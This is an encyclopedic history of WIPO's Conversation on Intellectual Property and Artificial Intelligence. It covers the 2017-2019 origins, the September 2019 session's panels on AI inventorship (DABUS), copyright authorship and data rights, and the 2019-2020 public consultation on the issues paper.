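# Founding and early sessions of the WIPO Conversation on IP and Frontier Technologies

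## Why WIPO started a discussion that would make no rules

The WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies was a series of international meetings on how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect intellectual property (IP). IP covers legal rights over inventions, creative works, brands, designs and confidential business information. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva, held the first meeting on 27 September 2019 under the title Conversation on IP and AI, and gave the series its wider name in 2021. Delegates came to exchange views. The organisers had decided in advance that there would be no draft treaty to consider and no decision to make.

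### WIPO and the rights it deals with

WIPO's Member States, which numbered 191 in October 2017, control its decisions, mainly through a General Assembly that meets every year. A permanent staff, the Secretariat, prepares papers, supports negotiations and runs WIPO's international filing systems. Official documents often call it the International Bureau. Deere Birkbeck, in *The Governance of the World Intellectual Property Organization*, put the staff's size at around 1,000 people in 2015. The General Assembly appoints a Director General to lead the Secretariat for a six-year term, which can be renewed once. Francis Gurry, who held the post when the Conversation began, had argued for something like it since 2017. As Director General, he could raise a subject, commission research and call a meeting, but only the Member States could make rules.

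The debate about AI and intellectual property is mostly about patents and copyright. A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the applicant must publish how the invention works. The invention must be new, capable of industrial use and not obvious to a person skilled in the field. Copyright covers creative expression such as books, music, pictures and software, and in most countries creators get it without applying.

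Lawmakers wrote both bodies of law with human inventors and authors in mind, so people in this field distinguish AI-assisted from AI-generated work. A chemist who uses a model to rank candidate compounds, then chooses and tests one, has made an AI-assisted invention. An invention is AI-generated if the system arrives at it without any human contribution that would make someone its inventor. The line between the two is debatable. Daniela Simone of University College London, an expert whom WIPO (2019) interviewed for the first meeting, asked whether AI was better understood as a creator or as a tool of human creators.

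### From office software to policy, 2017 to 2019

WIPO's first involvement with AI was as a user. Fees for international patent, trademark and design filings brought in 93% of its revenue in 2017, and the number of filings worldwide was rising fast. In a 2018 interview that WIPO reposted in January 2019, Gurry gave the 2016 totals as about 3.1 million patent applications and 7 million trademark applications. He pointed out that no human examiner could compare a new logo with millions of earlier ones.

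Gurry put the subject to Member States in October 2017. In an address that WIPO published, he suggested that the organisation begin to engage with AI and big data, "perhaps with baby steps", and take care to stay within its mandate. The same month, in WIPO Magazine's *Francis Gurry on the future of intellectual property* (2017), he proposed a space for "risk-free joint reflection", where countries and the companies that produced the technologies could hold non-binding discussions. The Secretariat later dated its first consultations with some Member States to September 2017, on the margins of the General Assembly, although that year's Assemblies opened on 2 October.

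The Secretariat then took a more practical step, asking national and regional IP offices on 11 October 2017 how they used AI. By 8 February 2018 it had 35 replies, and at least 17 of those offices used AI, according to WIPO's *Summary of the Replies to the Note on Applications of AI* (2018). They typically used it to sort patent applications by technical field, search for earlier inventions and compare trademark images. The Secretariat later put the total at more than 20 offices. Late replies explain at least part of the difference, since WIPO (2018) added those from the Philippines and the European Patent Office in March 2018.

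The offices then met in Geneva from 23 to 25 May 2018. The Secretariat had drafted 40 recommendations on information technology and AI in IP administration, and WIPO's *Recommendations from the Meeting on ICT Strategy and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records that delegations "generally accepted" them. Some needed more time or thought, and the Secretariat took the list to the committee that sets WIPO's technical standards. WIPO could get agreement on AI fairly quickly when the subject was software for IP offices, but Gurry asked for much less on whether the law itself should change. In September 2018, in WIPO's *2018 Address of the Director General* (2018), he called for a "conversation" about possible gaps in the IP system's treatment of data and AI, and added that he did not think the world was anywhere near formulating new rules.

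The first *WIPO Technology Trends* report, published in January 2019, provided the evidence base. It analysed more than 340,000 AI-related patent applications and 1.6 million scientific papers, going back to the 1950s, and collected comments from 27 AI specialists. At the press briefing, Gurry said he wanted to start a conversation among Member States without the "alarming false notion that we are going to lay out rules" (Saez, 2019, *WIPO Sheds Light On Artificial Intelligence Patenting Trends In New Report*).

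WIPO and the United Kingdom's IP office then held "AI: Decoding IP", a conference in London on 18 and 19 June 2019. In remarks WIPO published, Gurry said there that data posed the greatest difficulty. AI developers need large, open supplies of it, while enterprises want to keep some of theirs closed and hold rights in it. He also said that these questions would sooner or later need international answers, but that states' capacity to agree on anything was "extremely limited, to say the least".

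### How WIPO makes rules

Norm-setting is WIPO's term for negotiating treaties, recommendations and other common rules. Work on a treaty normally starts in a standing committee. The General Assembly created three of these in 1998: one for copyright, one for patents, and one for trademarks, designs and geographical indications (names that tie a product to a place). Each is open to all Member States and generally meets twice a year. Accredited observers, mostly industry bodies and other non-governmental organisations, may attend but not vote. The committee asks for studies, debates them and, if its members want a treaty, works on draft articles.

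If a committee finds that a draft has advanced far enough, the General Assembly can convene a diplomatic conference, which WIPO describes as a high-level meeting with the sole purpose of finalising a new treaty. An adopted treaty binds only the states that join it, and it takes effect only once enough states have joined. The treaty on integrated circuits that Member States concluded in 1989 never came into force.

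Proposals can sit at any of these stages for years. The General Assembly decided in 2005 to start work on simpler procedures for registering industrial designs, and the committee had draft articles and rules by 2011, according to AIPPI's *The Riyadh Design Law Treaty*, an account by an international association of IP practitioners. The decision to convene a diplomatic conference took another 11 years, the patent attorneys' federation FICPI (2024) noted. States adopted the treaty in Riyadh in November 2024, after what WIPO (2024) described as 20 years' work. Sylvie Forbin, the WIPO deputy director general responsible for copyright, told Member States in July 2026 that they had discussed a treaty for broadcasters for more than 27 years without success, according to Third World Network's *WIPO* (2026), a report by an advocacy group that follows the negotiations.

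WIPO's rule-making has not always been slow. In 1996 Member States adopted two treaties that adapted copyright and related rights to digital technology. A 2013 treaty on accessible books for blind and visually impaired readers had 41 accessions within five years. WIPO could therefore make rules about a new technology, as it had in 1996, but it had not done so recently.

### What the Secretariat planned instead

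The WIPO Secretariat's *Background Note* (2019), dated 12 March, described a meeting outside WIPO's rule-making process. It traced the idea to consultations with Member States and to WIPO's earlier work on AI, and cited no General Assembly decision or committee mandate. The meeting was meant to let Member States exchange views "for didactic purposes" and to formulate the right questions about AI's possible effect on the IP system. It would not cover general questions about AI, because other bodies already dealt with them. Invited specialists would lead the discussion in panels.

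The Secretariat listed four expected results:

- a better understanding of AI's impact on IP;
- a better understanding of what AI could do for IP administration;
- the right questions for continued discussion;
- a list of issues needing the urgent attention of Member States.

It then stated that the meeting was "neither intended to make any recommendation nor to propose any action". This excluded even non-binding recommendations, like the 40 that the IP offices had accepted the year before, as well as a treaty. The Secretariat planned to make video recordings of the meeting but no meeting report.

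The fourth result fits awkwardly with the rest because calling an issue urgent comes close to proposing that somebody act on it. The Secretariat did not explain how participants could call an issue urgent without also proposing action. It most likely meant that the meeting should only identify urgent issues, and that Member States would decide elsewhere whether to respond.

### The case for questions first

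The reasoning here is reconstructed from the background note and the speeches, because neither Gurry nor the Secretariat set it out as a formal argument. AI was changing fast, and its effects on the economy and the law were still hard to assess. Much of the knowledge needed to assess them lay with companies and researchers rather than with the government delegates who negotiate at WIPO. Negotiators who began drafting rules then would risk regulating the wrong thing, so WIPO first needed to work out with these experts which questions to ask.

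The patent figures supported the claim about speed well. About half of the AI-related applications that WIPO found from the 1950s onward dated from 2013 or later. In a speech reported by WIPO, Gurry told a United Nations summit on AI in May 2019 that the technology was moving much faster than anyone could formulate responses. The day before the first session, he said in Spain that nobody had time to make sense of one set of events before the next arrived (WIPO, 2019).

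But patent filings measure what companies hope to exploit, and Gurry himself called them imperfect indicators. The replies from IP offices described more modest results from AI in use. The United Kingdom's office had found that commercial tools for assigning applications to groups of examiners could not match its staff's 80% success rate. Finland's office had tested a system for finding earlier inventions, but it did not significantly speed up the search. Gurry took the filings as proof that the existing patent system was in heavy use for AI, which weakened any claim that it needed urgent replacement.

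WIPO's reason for waiting, that the effects were hard to assess, was true of the large questions. Nobody in 2019 could say with confidence whether patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation, or what would happen to composers' incomes once machine-made music was on sale. But some narrower questions were already quite precise, and authorities were acting despite the same uncertainty. Stephen Thaler, an AI developer based in the United States, had applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light and named his AI system, DABUS, as their inventor. The American, British and European patent offices would have to accept or refuse those applications whatever WIPO did. According to WIPO's *Summary of Conversation* (2019), the Japanese and European offices had also issued new guidelines for examining AI inventions, and the United States had asked for public comments on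 the subject in August 2019.

Saez reported that companies made up 26 of the 30 largest applicants for AI patents, led by IBM (8,290 inventions) and Microsoft (5,930), which supports the decision to invite people from industry for their expertise. The public sector had expertise too. Chinese universities and public research bodies held most of the main patent portfolios in deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress, and several IP offices, like WIPO itself, were building their own AI tools. The gap was wider between countries than between industry and the public sector. At the opening of the first session, Gurry spoke of a "very uneven capacity", with clear leaders and others trailing. For delegates from the trailing countries, a meeting intended to teach was useful in itself.

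The conclusion does not quite follow, even if all three premises are granted. Standing committees also commission studies and hold debates that lead to no treaty, so Member States could have put AI on the agenda of the patent and copyright committees without hurrying to make rules. Part of the case for a separate forum is that each WIPO committee handles particular kinds of right, while AI raised questions about several kinds at once and about data, much of which fell outside the traditional categories. A new forum was also free of the old disputes that filled the committees' agendas.

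The other reason was political. In the 2018 interview, Gurry said that the world was putting less energy into multilateral rule-making than at any point in the previous 70 years. In a published address to the WIPO Assemblies on 30 September 2019, three days after the first session, he said that the continued delay over the design treaty was an unwanted sign that WIPO could not move forward, at a time when technological change made it important to show that it could.

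This second reason led to the same format as the first but had different implications for what should come next. If the obstacle was ignorance, negotiation could follow once the Conversation had clarified the questions. But clearer questions would not overcome a lack of political will, and states might go on talking while others made the rules. Gurry saw that danger, and in the same address he warned of a race among countries and regions to set the global rule through their own legislation, leaving incompatible requirements for technologies that cross borders.

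He did not claim that the Conversation would prevent this. In WIPO's *Intellectual property in a data-driven world* (2019), an interview published the next day, he said the world was "light years away from any international position". He expected the Conversation to improve understanding of the issues and help governments form national positions, though these could turn out to be the competing positions he had just warned about.

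## The first session, September 2019

The first session ran from 10 a.m. until nearly 6 p.m. on Friday 27 September 2019. *Report on "WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence"*, by Fischer, one of three delegates from the institute of European patent attorneys, puts attendance at about 350. Gurry opened with seven observations. He said that AI was a general-purpose technology with a profound effect on the economy and society, that companies were investing heavily in it, that the public regarded it with both wonder and anxiety, and that governments had begun to plan for it and regulate it. He also stressed that countries had uneven capacity, that IP was only one of many policy questions, and that these questions crossed borders. According to WIPO's record, he said that if regulators went in "all sorts of directions", the technology would have trouble working across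 countries.

### Panels and panellists

WIPO's *Provisional Program* (2019) lists six panels of 50 minutes to an hour, each with a moderator and four panellists. The data scientist Nuria Oliver sat on two panels, so there were 23 panellists in all. After lunch the Secretariat presented WIPO's AI tools and showed video messages from experts.

| Panel theme | Moderator | Panellists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the IP system and IP policy | Francis Gurry, WIPO | Andrei Iancu (US Patent and Trademark Office), Nuria Oliver (Data-Pop Alliance, Vodafone Institute), Karin Mayer Rubinstein (Israel Advanced Technology Industries), Zeng Zhihua (China's IP office) |
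| Patents | Marco Alemán, WIPO | Belinda Gascoyne (IBM), Zhixiang Liang (Baidu), Toshimoto Mitomo (Sony), Beat Weibel (Siemens) |
| Governance and development | Tim Moss, UK IP office | Tom Ogada (African Centre for Technology Studies), Nuria Oliver, Santiago Wills (Colombia's ambassador to the World Trade Organization), Sharmaine Wu (Singapore's IP office) |
| Copyright | Karyn Temple, US Copyright Office | Pravin Anand (Anand and Anand, a law firm), Andres Guadamuz (University of Sussex), Tobias McKenney (Google), Pierre Sirinelli (University of Paris 1) |
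| Data | Ryan Abbott, University of Surrey | Erich Andersen (Microsoft), Virginie Fossoul (European Commission), Jonathan Osha (AIPPI), Andreas Wiebe (University of Göttingen) |
| AI in IP offices | Andy Bartlett, UK IP office | Aleksander Gorbunov (Russia), Gyudong Han (South Korea), Miguel Ortega (European Union), Frances Roden (Australia) |

Nine of the 23 panellists worked for governments, IP offices or the European Union, and six for large companies. Three were law professors or lecturers. Mayer Rubinstein and Osha spoke for associations, Ogada and Oliver came from research organisations, and Anand was a lawyer in private practice. Officials also moderated five of the six panels.

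The Secretariat had wanted delegates to learn from AI experts, but the companies mostly sent IP lawyers. Oliver is the only panellist in WIPO's *Moderators and Panelists' Profiles* (2019) whose career was in AI research. The others knew a good deal about how AI was straining patent and copyright law, but few could have told delegates at first hand what the technology could do.

Nobody on the programme represented writers, composers, performers, publishers or record companies, although the copyright panel discussed whether machines would compete with human creators. Sirinelli came closest, as vice-president of an international association for authors' rights, but WIPO listed him as a law professor. Libraries, schools, consumers and digital-rights groups had no panellist either. Four days later, seven such groups complained to Gurry about a different WIPO conference. Their letter (Creative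 Commons, 2019) objected that seven of the ten speakers on its education panel represented commercial rights holders, and the groups said they had seen a similar bias at other WIPO events. They did not mention the AI session, where the imbalance was different because the creative industries were missing too.

### Who could take part

WIPO invited only representatives of Member States and observers accredited to the General Assembly, according to its background note. Each panel was to leave time for discussion between panellists and participants. Everyone else could watch the live webcast or the recordings but could not ask questions.

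WIPO nevertheless called the session "an open forum" in a July 2020 press release, and its web page on the whole series uses the phrase "open, inclusive, multi-stakeholder forum". The description is partly accurate, since the session was webcast and most panellists came from outside government. However, only governments and accredited observers could take part from the floor. A start-up or a songwriter without an accredited organisation could not join in until 2020, when WIPO let the public register.

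The Secretariat had also said that it would not produce a meeting report, but on 31 October 2019 it published a 16-page summary. WIPO committee reports usually set out what each delegation said. The summary instead attributes the panel arguments to unnamed panellists and records very little from the floor, so it is a poor guide to how Member States reacted to the session. Many of the panellists' names come from *IP and AI* (Stephens, 2019), a report by a lawyer at the firm Bird & Bird that covers only the legal discussions.

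### Whether an AI system can be an inventor

The patent panel's test case was DABUS. The right to a patent normally starts with the inventor, so the questions of who made an invention and who should own the patent usually have the same answer. Thaler had separated them by listing himself only as the applicant. WIPO recorded five possible owners: the machine, its owner, its developer, the supplier of the data and the people who trained it.

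The panel also discussed a car chassis designed by a Siemens AI system. Engineers had difficulty explaining why the system had arrived at that construction, Fischer reported. Beat Weibel, Siemens's chief IP counsel, saw three ways to name an inventor in such a case:

- The applicant could pretend that a person had made the invention. Weibel thought this a bad solution in the long run, and in the United States a wrongly named inventor can amount to fraud and make the patent unenforceable.
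- The applicant could name the machine, as Thaler had. But machines have no rights or duties, and a reward means nothing to them.
- Legislators could widen the definition of an inventor to include the legal person, usually a company, that controls the AI system. Weibel preferred this.

Weibel's solution would suit large companies, and all four panellists worked for large companies. It would also make the choice of inventor depend on whether an invention was AI-assisted or AI-generated. An engineer who had worked with the system would be the inventor in the first case and the employer would be in the second, and the employer would be in a good position to decide which case applied. Neither Stephens nor the Secretariat recorded anyone raising this problem.

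Some countries rely on the Paris Convention, the main treaty on industrial property, when they insist on a human inventor. One panellist pointed out that the treaty only gives inventors the right to be named on the patent, which leaves open whether an inventor must be human.

The panellists agreed that AI-generated inventions should be patentable. A company that could not obtain a patent might keep its invention secret. Companies were already tempted to guard their training data for this reason. But applicants must describe an invention fully, which may be impossible if nobody understands what the system did. That objection seems weak for something like the chassis, because a competitor could build it from a good drawing without knowing how the software found the shape. It is stronger when the invention is itself a trained model.

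A participant asked what could be done about this and recalled the Budapest Treaty, which dealt with a similar difficulty over micro-organisms by letting applicants deposit samples. A panellist replied that disclosure might be part of a larger problem of holding machines and their operators accountable, and referred to research on "explainable AI". The panel left unanswered whether obviousness should be judged by the standard of a skilled person or a skilled machine if machines invent.

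Courts and patent offices have since largely agreed that an inventor must be human, according to the American law firm Brooks Kushman (2026). But when the UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's appeal in 2023, it said it was not deciding whether inventions made by AI should be patentable, the news site Verdict reported.

Ryan Abbott led Thaler's legal team in Britain, according to Managing IP's *AI can't invent, UK Supreme Court rules*. At the first session, Abbott moderated the data panel and recorded a video message, but he did not sit on the patent panel, so that panel had nobody closely involved with the applications to defend them.

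Inconsistent patent rules were the more immediate problem for companies with ordinary AI-related inventions. Belinda Gascoyne of IBM said that countries differed on what could be patented, and that in some countries the patent office and the courts also differed. American courts had made software patents uncertain since a Supreme Court decision on computerised business methods, and the patent office's new guidelines could not bind the courts. In Europe, a pending case on computer simulations threatened to unsettle the rules, since someone might argue that AI merely simulates the human brain. Gascoyne preferred Japan's recent guidance, which treated AI much like any other technology. All four panellists wanted more coordination among countries. This was probably the day's clearest demand for common rules, although the meeting could not recommend any.

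### Three approaches to authorship

The copyright panel disagreed more. WIPO distinguished three national approaches to works made by computers:

- Most countries, including the United States, Australia and those of continental Europe, require human creativity.
- The United Kingdom, Ireland, South Africa, New Zealand and India treat the person who arranged for the work to be made as its author.
- Japan seemed to be exploring a system that would reward investment in creating the work.

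Andres Guadamuz, who teaches IP law at the University of Sussex, thought the British approach was best. Under a 1988 act, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements needed to create it. He worried that human creators might be unable to compete with machine-made works if those works were free for anyone to use. For five years he had played his students music and shown them pictures, and they had found it harder and harder to tell which ones a machine had made.

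Pierre Sirinelli doubted that copyright could cover such works at all. In countries such as France, originality means the imprint of an author's personality. Sirinelli did not think a machine's arbitrary choices met this standard, because he considered them merely cold, whereas a human's are subjective. He saw a problem in countries that reward effort and investment too, because the effort goes into building the AI system, and the work then appears at the press of a button. In his view, lawmakers also could not borrow the rule that passes copyright from employee to employer, because there is no human creator to pass it on. He thought these works could be protected either by a sui generis right, meaning a new kind of right outside copyright, or by removing the link between copyright and a human being.

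Part of this argument doesn't apply to the British rule, under which a work has an author whether or not it expresses anyone's personality. The rule is less clear about who that author is. If one company trains a system and a customer types in a request, both have made arrangements necessary for the work.

Pravin Anand offered two arguments from Indian law. The first, as Stephens reported it, was that Indian courts had accepted idols and animals as legal entities that could own copyright, so a machine should qualify too. But a copyright owner need not be the work's creator, and companies, for example, can own copyright. His second, stronger argument was that Indian law already deems certain people to be authors, such as whoever takes the initiative and responsibility for making a film, and that legislators or courts could extend this to AI. The Indian Copyright Office has since ruled that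 an AI-generated work can have copyright but that the AI system cannot be its author (Thyagarajan, *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*). In the United States, Thaler exhausted his appeals when the Supreme Court declined to hear his copyright case, which left in place a requirement of human authorship, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Tobias McKenney of Google discussed the works that developers use for training. Researchers who fear infringing copyright tend to choose old books no longer in copyright, and a model trained on those may absorb the views of past centuries on race and gender. Some copyright exceptions also require researchers to destroy their copies after use, so nobody can check the data for bias later. Both points support wider exceptions, which would also save Google money. Licensing was another possibility, and some datasets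 already consisted of works under Creative Commons licences. The panel included no publisher or composer, who might have had more to say about licensing.

### Whether data needs a property right

Much of the raw data used to train AI has no legal owner. Copyright may cover individual works in a dataset, and a company can protect data by keeping it confidential, but a plain collection of measurements often has neither protection. Andrei Iancu, the head of the US patent office, had asked in the opening panel whether a new right in training data would encourage companies to share it. In theory, a company that owned its data could disclose it without losing control of it, as an inventor does with a patented invention.

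Andreas Wiebe of the University of Göttingen argued that nobody needs a right in data as an incentive to produce more of it, because people and machines produce it anyway. He thought the real question was whether a right was needed to protect data when it is disclosed. Another objection was that a right in data would be too broad. Existing IP rights protect meaningful things such as works, know-how and inventions, but a right in data as such would cover the raw signs in which any information is recorded. One panellist feared that this would keep data from researchers.

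Leaving the law unchanged also had a drawback, since companies held large amounts of data in secret. Competition law was a doubtful remedy because it is hard to show that data gives a company market power. Compulsory sharing would deal with the problem directly, and Europe had required it in banking, but Wiebe and Virginie Fossoul of the European Commission thought it too extreme as a general rule. Fossoul preferred to encourage voluntary sharing until governments understood the markets better. Erich Andersen said Microsoft had drafted three model agreements for this purpose.

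Jonathan Osha had asked AIPPI's members whether AI data needed a new right, and to his surprise they split evenly. He concluded that the question was too general and should be asked separately for vast unstructured pools of data and for data prepared for training. Japan had already taken a middle course, adding protection for certain data to its unfair competition law and changing its copyright law to let people analyse some protected works.

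### The gap between countries

Tom Ogada, the only panellist from an African organisation, warned that AI would widen the technology gap. The governance panel heard an estimate that by 2030 AI would account for 20 to 25% of the net economic benefit in developed countries, compared with 5 to 15% in developing ones. WIPO gave no source for these figures and did not define "net economic benefit". Developed countries were expected to gain more because they had more skilled workers, more reason to invest and wider internet access, which reached 90% or more of their people and about 32% of people in Africa.

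African governments faced another dilemma because they needed jobs for a growing young population, but AI was expected to automate some existing work. Ogada hoped AI could create jobs as well as raise productivity. An estimated 62% of jobs in Africa were in the informal sector, and digital platforms might help bring them into the formal economy. Farming could also benefit. But countries that could not build their own systems would depend on algorithms designed elsewhere, and their citizens would be harmed by any faulty decisions those algorithms produced.

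Little of the recorded discussion concerned IP law. It dealt with infrastructure, employment and accountability, and did not address whether stronger or weaker patents would help a country catch up. Singapore, the country of panellist Sharmaine Wu, had chosen voluntary guidance on AI because it feared early legislation would stifle innovation. Another panellist thought the rules, including IP rules, should evolve.

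The last panel returned to practical matters. Australia's IP office had a tool that helped people without lawyers apply for trademarks, and successful applications among the tool's users had risen by 20%. The office's tools for examiners were less accurate, and China's office was still some way from meeting its users' needs. The panellists agreed that AI would not change the criteria for granting rights. One urged IP offices to pool their data, because no national system had enough to train these tools well.

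### Gurry's plan for the next step

In closing, Gurry said he had seen considerable interest from Member States and "no resistance so far". He reminded the audience that Member States controlled everything WIPO did, then proposed moving from general talks to a more structured discussion. The process he proposed would depart slightly from WIPO's usual approach and draw on researchers and companies as well as governments. WIPO's *Revised issues paper on intellectual property policy and artificial intelligence* later stated that participants had "agreed in outline" on a plan. The Secretariat's October 2019 summary records only Gurry's proposal, so participants probably agreed only in the sense that nobody objected.

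Under Gurry's timetable, the Secretariat would publish an issues paper with a list of questions in November 2019. Governments and anyone else interested could send comments until the end of January 2020, and WIPO would post them all online. It would then revise the list and hold an open meeting in May 2020 on the questions and the process. Rule-making would not be on the agenda, because Gurry considered it a long way off and a matter for governments.

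## The list of questions and the public consultation

The Secretariat published WIPO's *Draft Issues Paper on Intellectual Property Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 13 December 2019, a few weeks later than Gurry had planned. The nine-page paper has 41 numbered questions, grouped into 13 issues. The Secretariat asked respondents whether these were the right questions and whether any were missing, and told them that answers to them were "not required at this stage". As Gurry had proposed, anyone could comment and WIPO would publish every comment. The deadline was 14 February 2020.

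Consulting on the wording of the questions suited a process that had ruled out recommendations, because a government could improve a question without committing itself to an answer. The wording also mattered more than usual, because respondents could change nothing else.

### The six areas

The questions ranged from technical points of patent law to the purpose of copyright:

- Patents (issues 1 to 5): Should examiners judge obviousness by the standard of a skilled person, or of an algorithm trained in the same field? Should applicants deposit algorithms, as they already deposit micro-organisms?
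- Copyright (issues 6 to 9): Could an AI system become a legal person that holds copyright and that people buy and sell like a company? Who should own the copyright in a deep fake, a simulated likeness of a real person?
- Data (issue 10): Does data need new rights, or do existing laws, contracts and technical measures protect it well enough?
- Designs (issue 11): Should the law protect a design that an AI system produced on its own?
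- Technology gap (issue 12): Which IP policies might help to contain or reduce the gap in AI capacity?
- Accountability of IP offices (issue 13): How can an office remain accountable when an AI system decides an application, and does the law need to change to let it decide?

The Secretariat also asked, under Issue 5, whether it was too early to consider the future of patents for AI-generated inventions at all.

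### Who should be named as inventor

In Issue 1, the Secretariat wrote that AI was usually just a tool, but that "it would now seem clear that inventions can be autonomously generated by AI". It added that some applicants had already named an AI system as inventor, as Thaler had with DABUS. It then asked whether the law should allow or require this, or require a human inventor instead. If the law required a human, legislators could set rules for identifying that person, or leave the choice to company policy and disputes to the courts. The Secretariat also asked who should own the patent, and whether the law should refuse patents on AI-generated inventions altogether.

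One Member State pointed out in a submission that WIPO published that the question about refusing patents should have come before the others, because an invention that cannot be patented does not need a named inventor. The Member State also noticed that the Secretariat had repeated the question under Issue 2, and so did AIPPI UK, the British group of the IP practitioners' association.

Many respondents answered the question about inventorship. Intel wrote that an inventor must be human, according to the patent news site IPWatchdog (2020). Philips thought the usual test, that whoever contributed to solving a problem is an inventor, still worked. Ericsson thought the concept of inventorship might need revising once artificial general intelligence existed, but not before. Members of CIPA, which represents British patent attorneys, were divided. Many would accept an AI inventor if a human who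 had made the same contribution would count as one. Others wanted at least one human inventor on every application. Better evidence about AI would not settle this disagreement, which was about whether inventorship depends on the contribution or on who made it.

Other respondents questioned the premise. IBM UK and Siemens asked the Secretariat to clarify what "autonomously generated" meant. FICPI's *Submissions on Draft Issues Paper on Intellectual Property Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed first establishing whether AI could invent something without a human giving it a problem, whether it could find a new solution to a problem that a human had set, and whether it could contribute enough to count as a co-inventor if it were human or could only assist. Setting a problem does not usually make someone the inventor of the solution, so an AI system that relied on people for its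 problems could still produce an invention with no obvious human inventor.

Germany raised a practical difficulty in its comments, which WIPO posted as a marked-up copy of the draft. Patent offices did not ask applicants whether AI had made an invention, so they could apply a special rule for AI-generated inventions only if applicants volunteered the information. Applicants would have good reason not to disclose it if they stood to lose a patent by doing so.

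### Whether training on copyright works infringes

Developers train AI systems on large collections of text, images and music, and they usually have to copy the works to do so. Copyright lets its holder control copying, subject to exceptions that differ from country to country. Under Issue 7 the Secretariat asked whether training on copyright works without permission should count as infringement. Most of its other questions explored what would follow if it did:

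- How would this affect the development of AI and the free flow of data?
- Should there be an exception for limited purposes, such as research or non-commercial works made by users?
- How would it fit with existing exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large numbers of works?
- Would governments need to make licensing easier?
- How could anyone detect unauthorised training and enforce the law against it?

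The Secretariat asked whether training should count as infringement and continued, "If not, should an explicit exception be made". The second question made sense only if the answer to the first was yes, because an exception excuses something that would otherwise be an infringement. AIPPI UK spotted the mistake, and the Secretariat corrected it in the revised paper.

The list was also lopsided, because the Secretariat asked how a finding of infringement would affect AI developers but not how free use would affect authors and publishers. Not all publishers seem to have minded. The News Media Alliance, which represents American news publishers, called the Issue 7 questions "important and well-articulated" in a comment that WIPO quoted in *More than 250 Submissions Received on AI and IP Policy Public Consultation* (2020).

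The revised paper added more questions about rights holders' concerns. The Secretariat asked whether compulsory membership of collective management societies, which license works for many owners at once, would make licensing easier. It also asked whether developers should have to keep logs of their training data, whether a system infringes if its output resembles a work it was trained on, and who the infringer would be. WIPO's current web page on AI lists proper payment for training among the matters still under discussion worldwide, with "different approaches emerging". Its 2026 editor's note to the revised paper describes many of the issues as still highly relevant.

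### Who responded

WIPO announced on 20 February 2020 that it had received more than 250 submissions. Its online list has 264 records, though some are translations of others. WIPO classes 120 as from individuals, 60 as from corporations and 46 as from non-governmental organisations. Another 35 came from 23 Member States, and three came from intergovernmental bodies: the European Union, its IP office and the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries.

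WIPO categorized the commenters loosely, counting universities and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition as individuals, and the Wikimedia Foundation and the American Bar Association as corporations. The share of comments from private persons was therefore smaller than the share listed under individuals.

The consultation brought in people who had been missing from the September panels. Associations of record companies, music publishers, writers, actors and book publishers commented, as did libraries and Creative Commons. The actors' federation commented only on deep fakes. Governments were less evenly represented, and Morocco was the only African Member State to respond. IPWatchdog noted that the European Patent Office had sent nothing, and that the American comments came from the copyright office, not the patent office.

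WIPO picked out nine comments for its announcement. Eight praised the paper or the consultation. The other came from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore Law School in Kenya, which wanted the discussion for countries in the global south to focus on institutions and infrastructure.

### Four different views of the task

Germany wanted to establish the facts before discussing rights. It asked for a glossary and, before existing rights narrowed the discussion, an open debate on whether AI needed a new type of right. One purpose of copyright is to encourage works that nobody would otherwise create. Germany observed that AI had developed rapidly without such protection, which could mean that it needed none. This is better evidence about AI systems than about their output, since investment in the technology does not show that anyone would publish machine-made novels without copyright. But it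 was reasonable to ask supporters of a new right to prove the need for it. Germany also wanted to know which creative industries used AI, and how patent offices would cope if AI produced a surge of applications.

Knowledge Ecology International (2020), a group that campaigns for wider access to knowledge and medicines, ignored the request to hold back answers. It opposed patents, copyright and design rights for anything AI produced on its own, and proposed audits of people who claimed to have invented something themselves. It replied only "Whoa" to the question of whether an AI system could become a legal person. It feared that machines could produce so many protected works and inventions that they would block human creators. It thought it was "far too early" to decide the future of the patent system, because people could barely define the terms and a badly designed right would be extremely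 difficult to undo. It was more willing to act on training data. It argued that countries without copyright exceptions would fall behind in AI, but that some of the services that benefited from the exceptions might eventually have to share their data and insights.

Olugbenga, a Nigerian respondent, took almost the opposite view of patents, arguing in comments published by WIPO that refusing patents on AI-generated inventions would leave little reward for the time and money behind them. Olugbenga said the law should link each invention to the person who created the AI system, possibly through a special form of joint ownership. Olugbenga also said that each government should decide for itself how AI and IP interact, and that poorer countries should get help to benefit from the technology.

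Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank, was more worried about the rights themselves. It asked participants to consider whether IP rights in AI products would obstruct technology transfer to developing countries, according to CIPIT's *Intellectual Property (IP) & Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The two African contributors agreed that development mattered but expected patents to affect it differently.

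### What changed in the revised paper

The revised paper came out on 21 May 2020, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and WIPO (2020) announced it on 29 May. The number of issues rose from 13 to 16. The number of questions roughly doubled, based on a comparison with the 2026 edition of the revised paper, WIPO's *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

| Area | Questions in the draft | Questions in the revised paper |
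|---|---|---|
| Glossary | none | 3 |
| Patents | 17 | 25 |
| Copyright | 11 | 24 |
| Data | 8 | 9 |
| Designs | 2 | 4 |
| Trademarks | none | 6 |
| Trade secrets | none | 7 |
| Technology gap | 1 | 2 |
| Accountability of IP offices | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 41 | 85 |

IPWatchdog's *WIPO Revises and Expands AI Policy Issues* (2020) said the changes on copyright, data and designs were not substantial. That seems fair for data, but the number of copyright questions more than doubled.

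The glossary addressed the most common complaint about the draft. The Secretariat defined AI-generated output as produced "without human intervention", and AI-assisted output as produced with "material human intervention and/or direction". Some output may fit neither definition. If someone types a one-line request, they have intervened, so the result is not AI-generated, but the intervention may be too slight to count as material. The Secretariat seems to have noticed this problem, because it asked how much human input should be considered material and whether the law should make this distinction at all.

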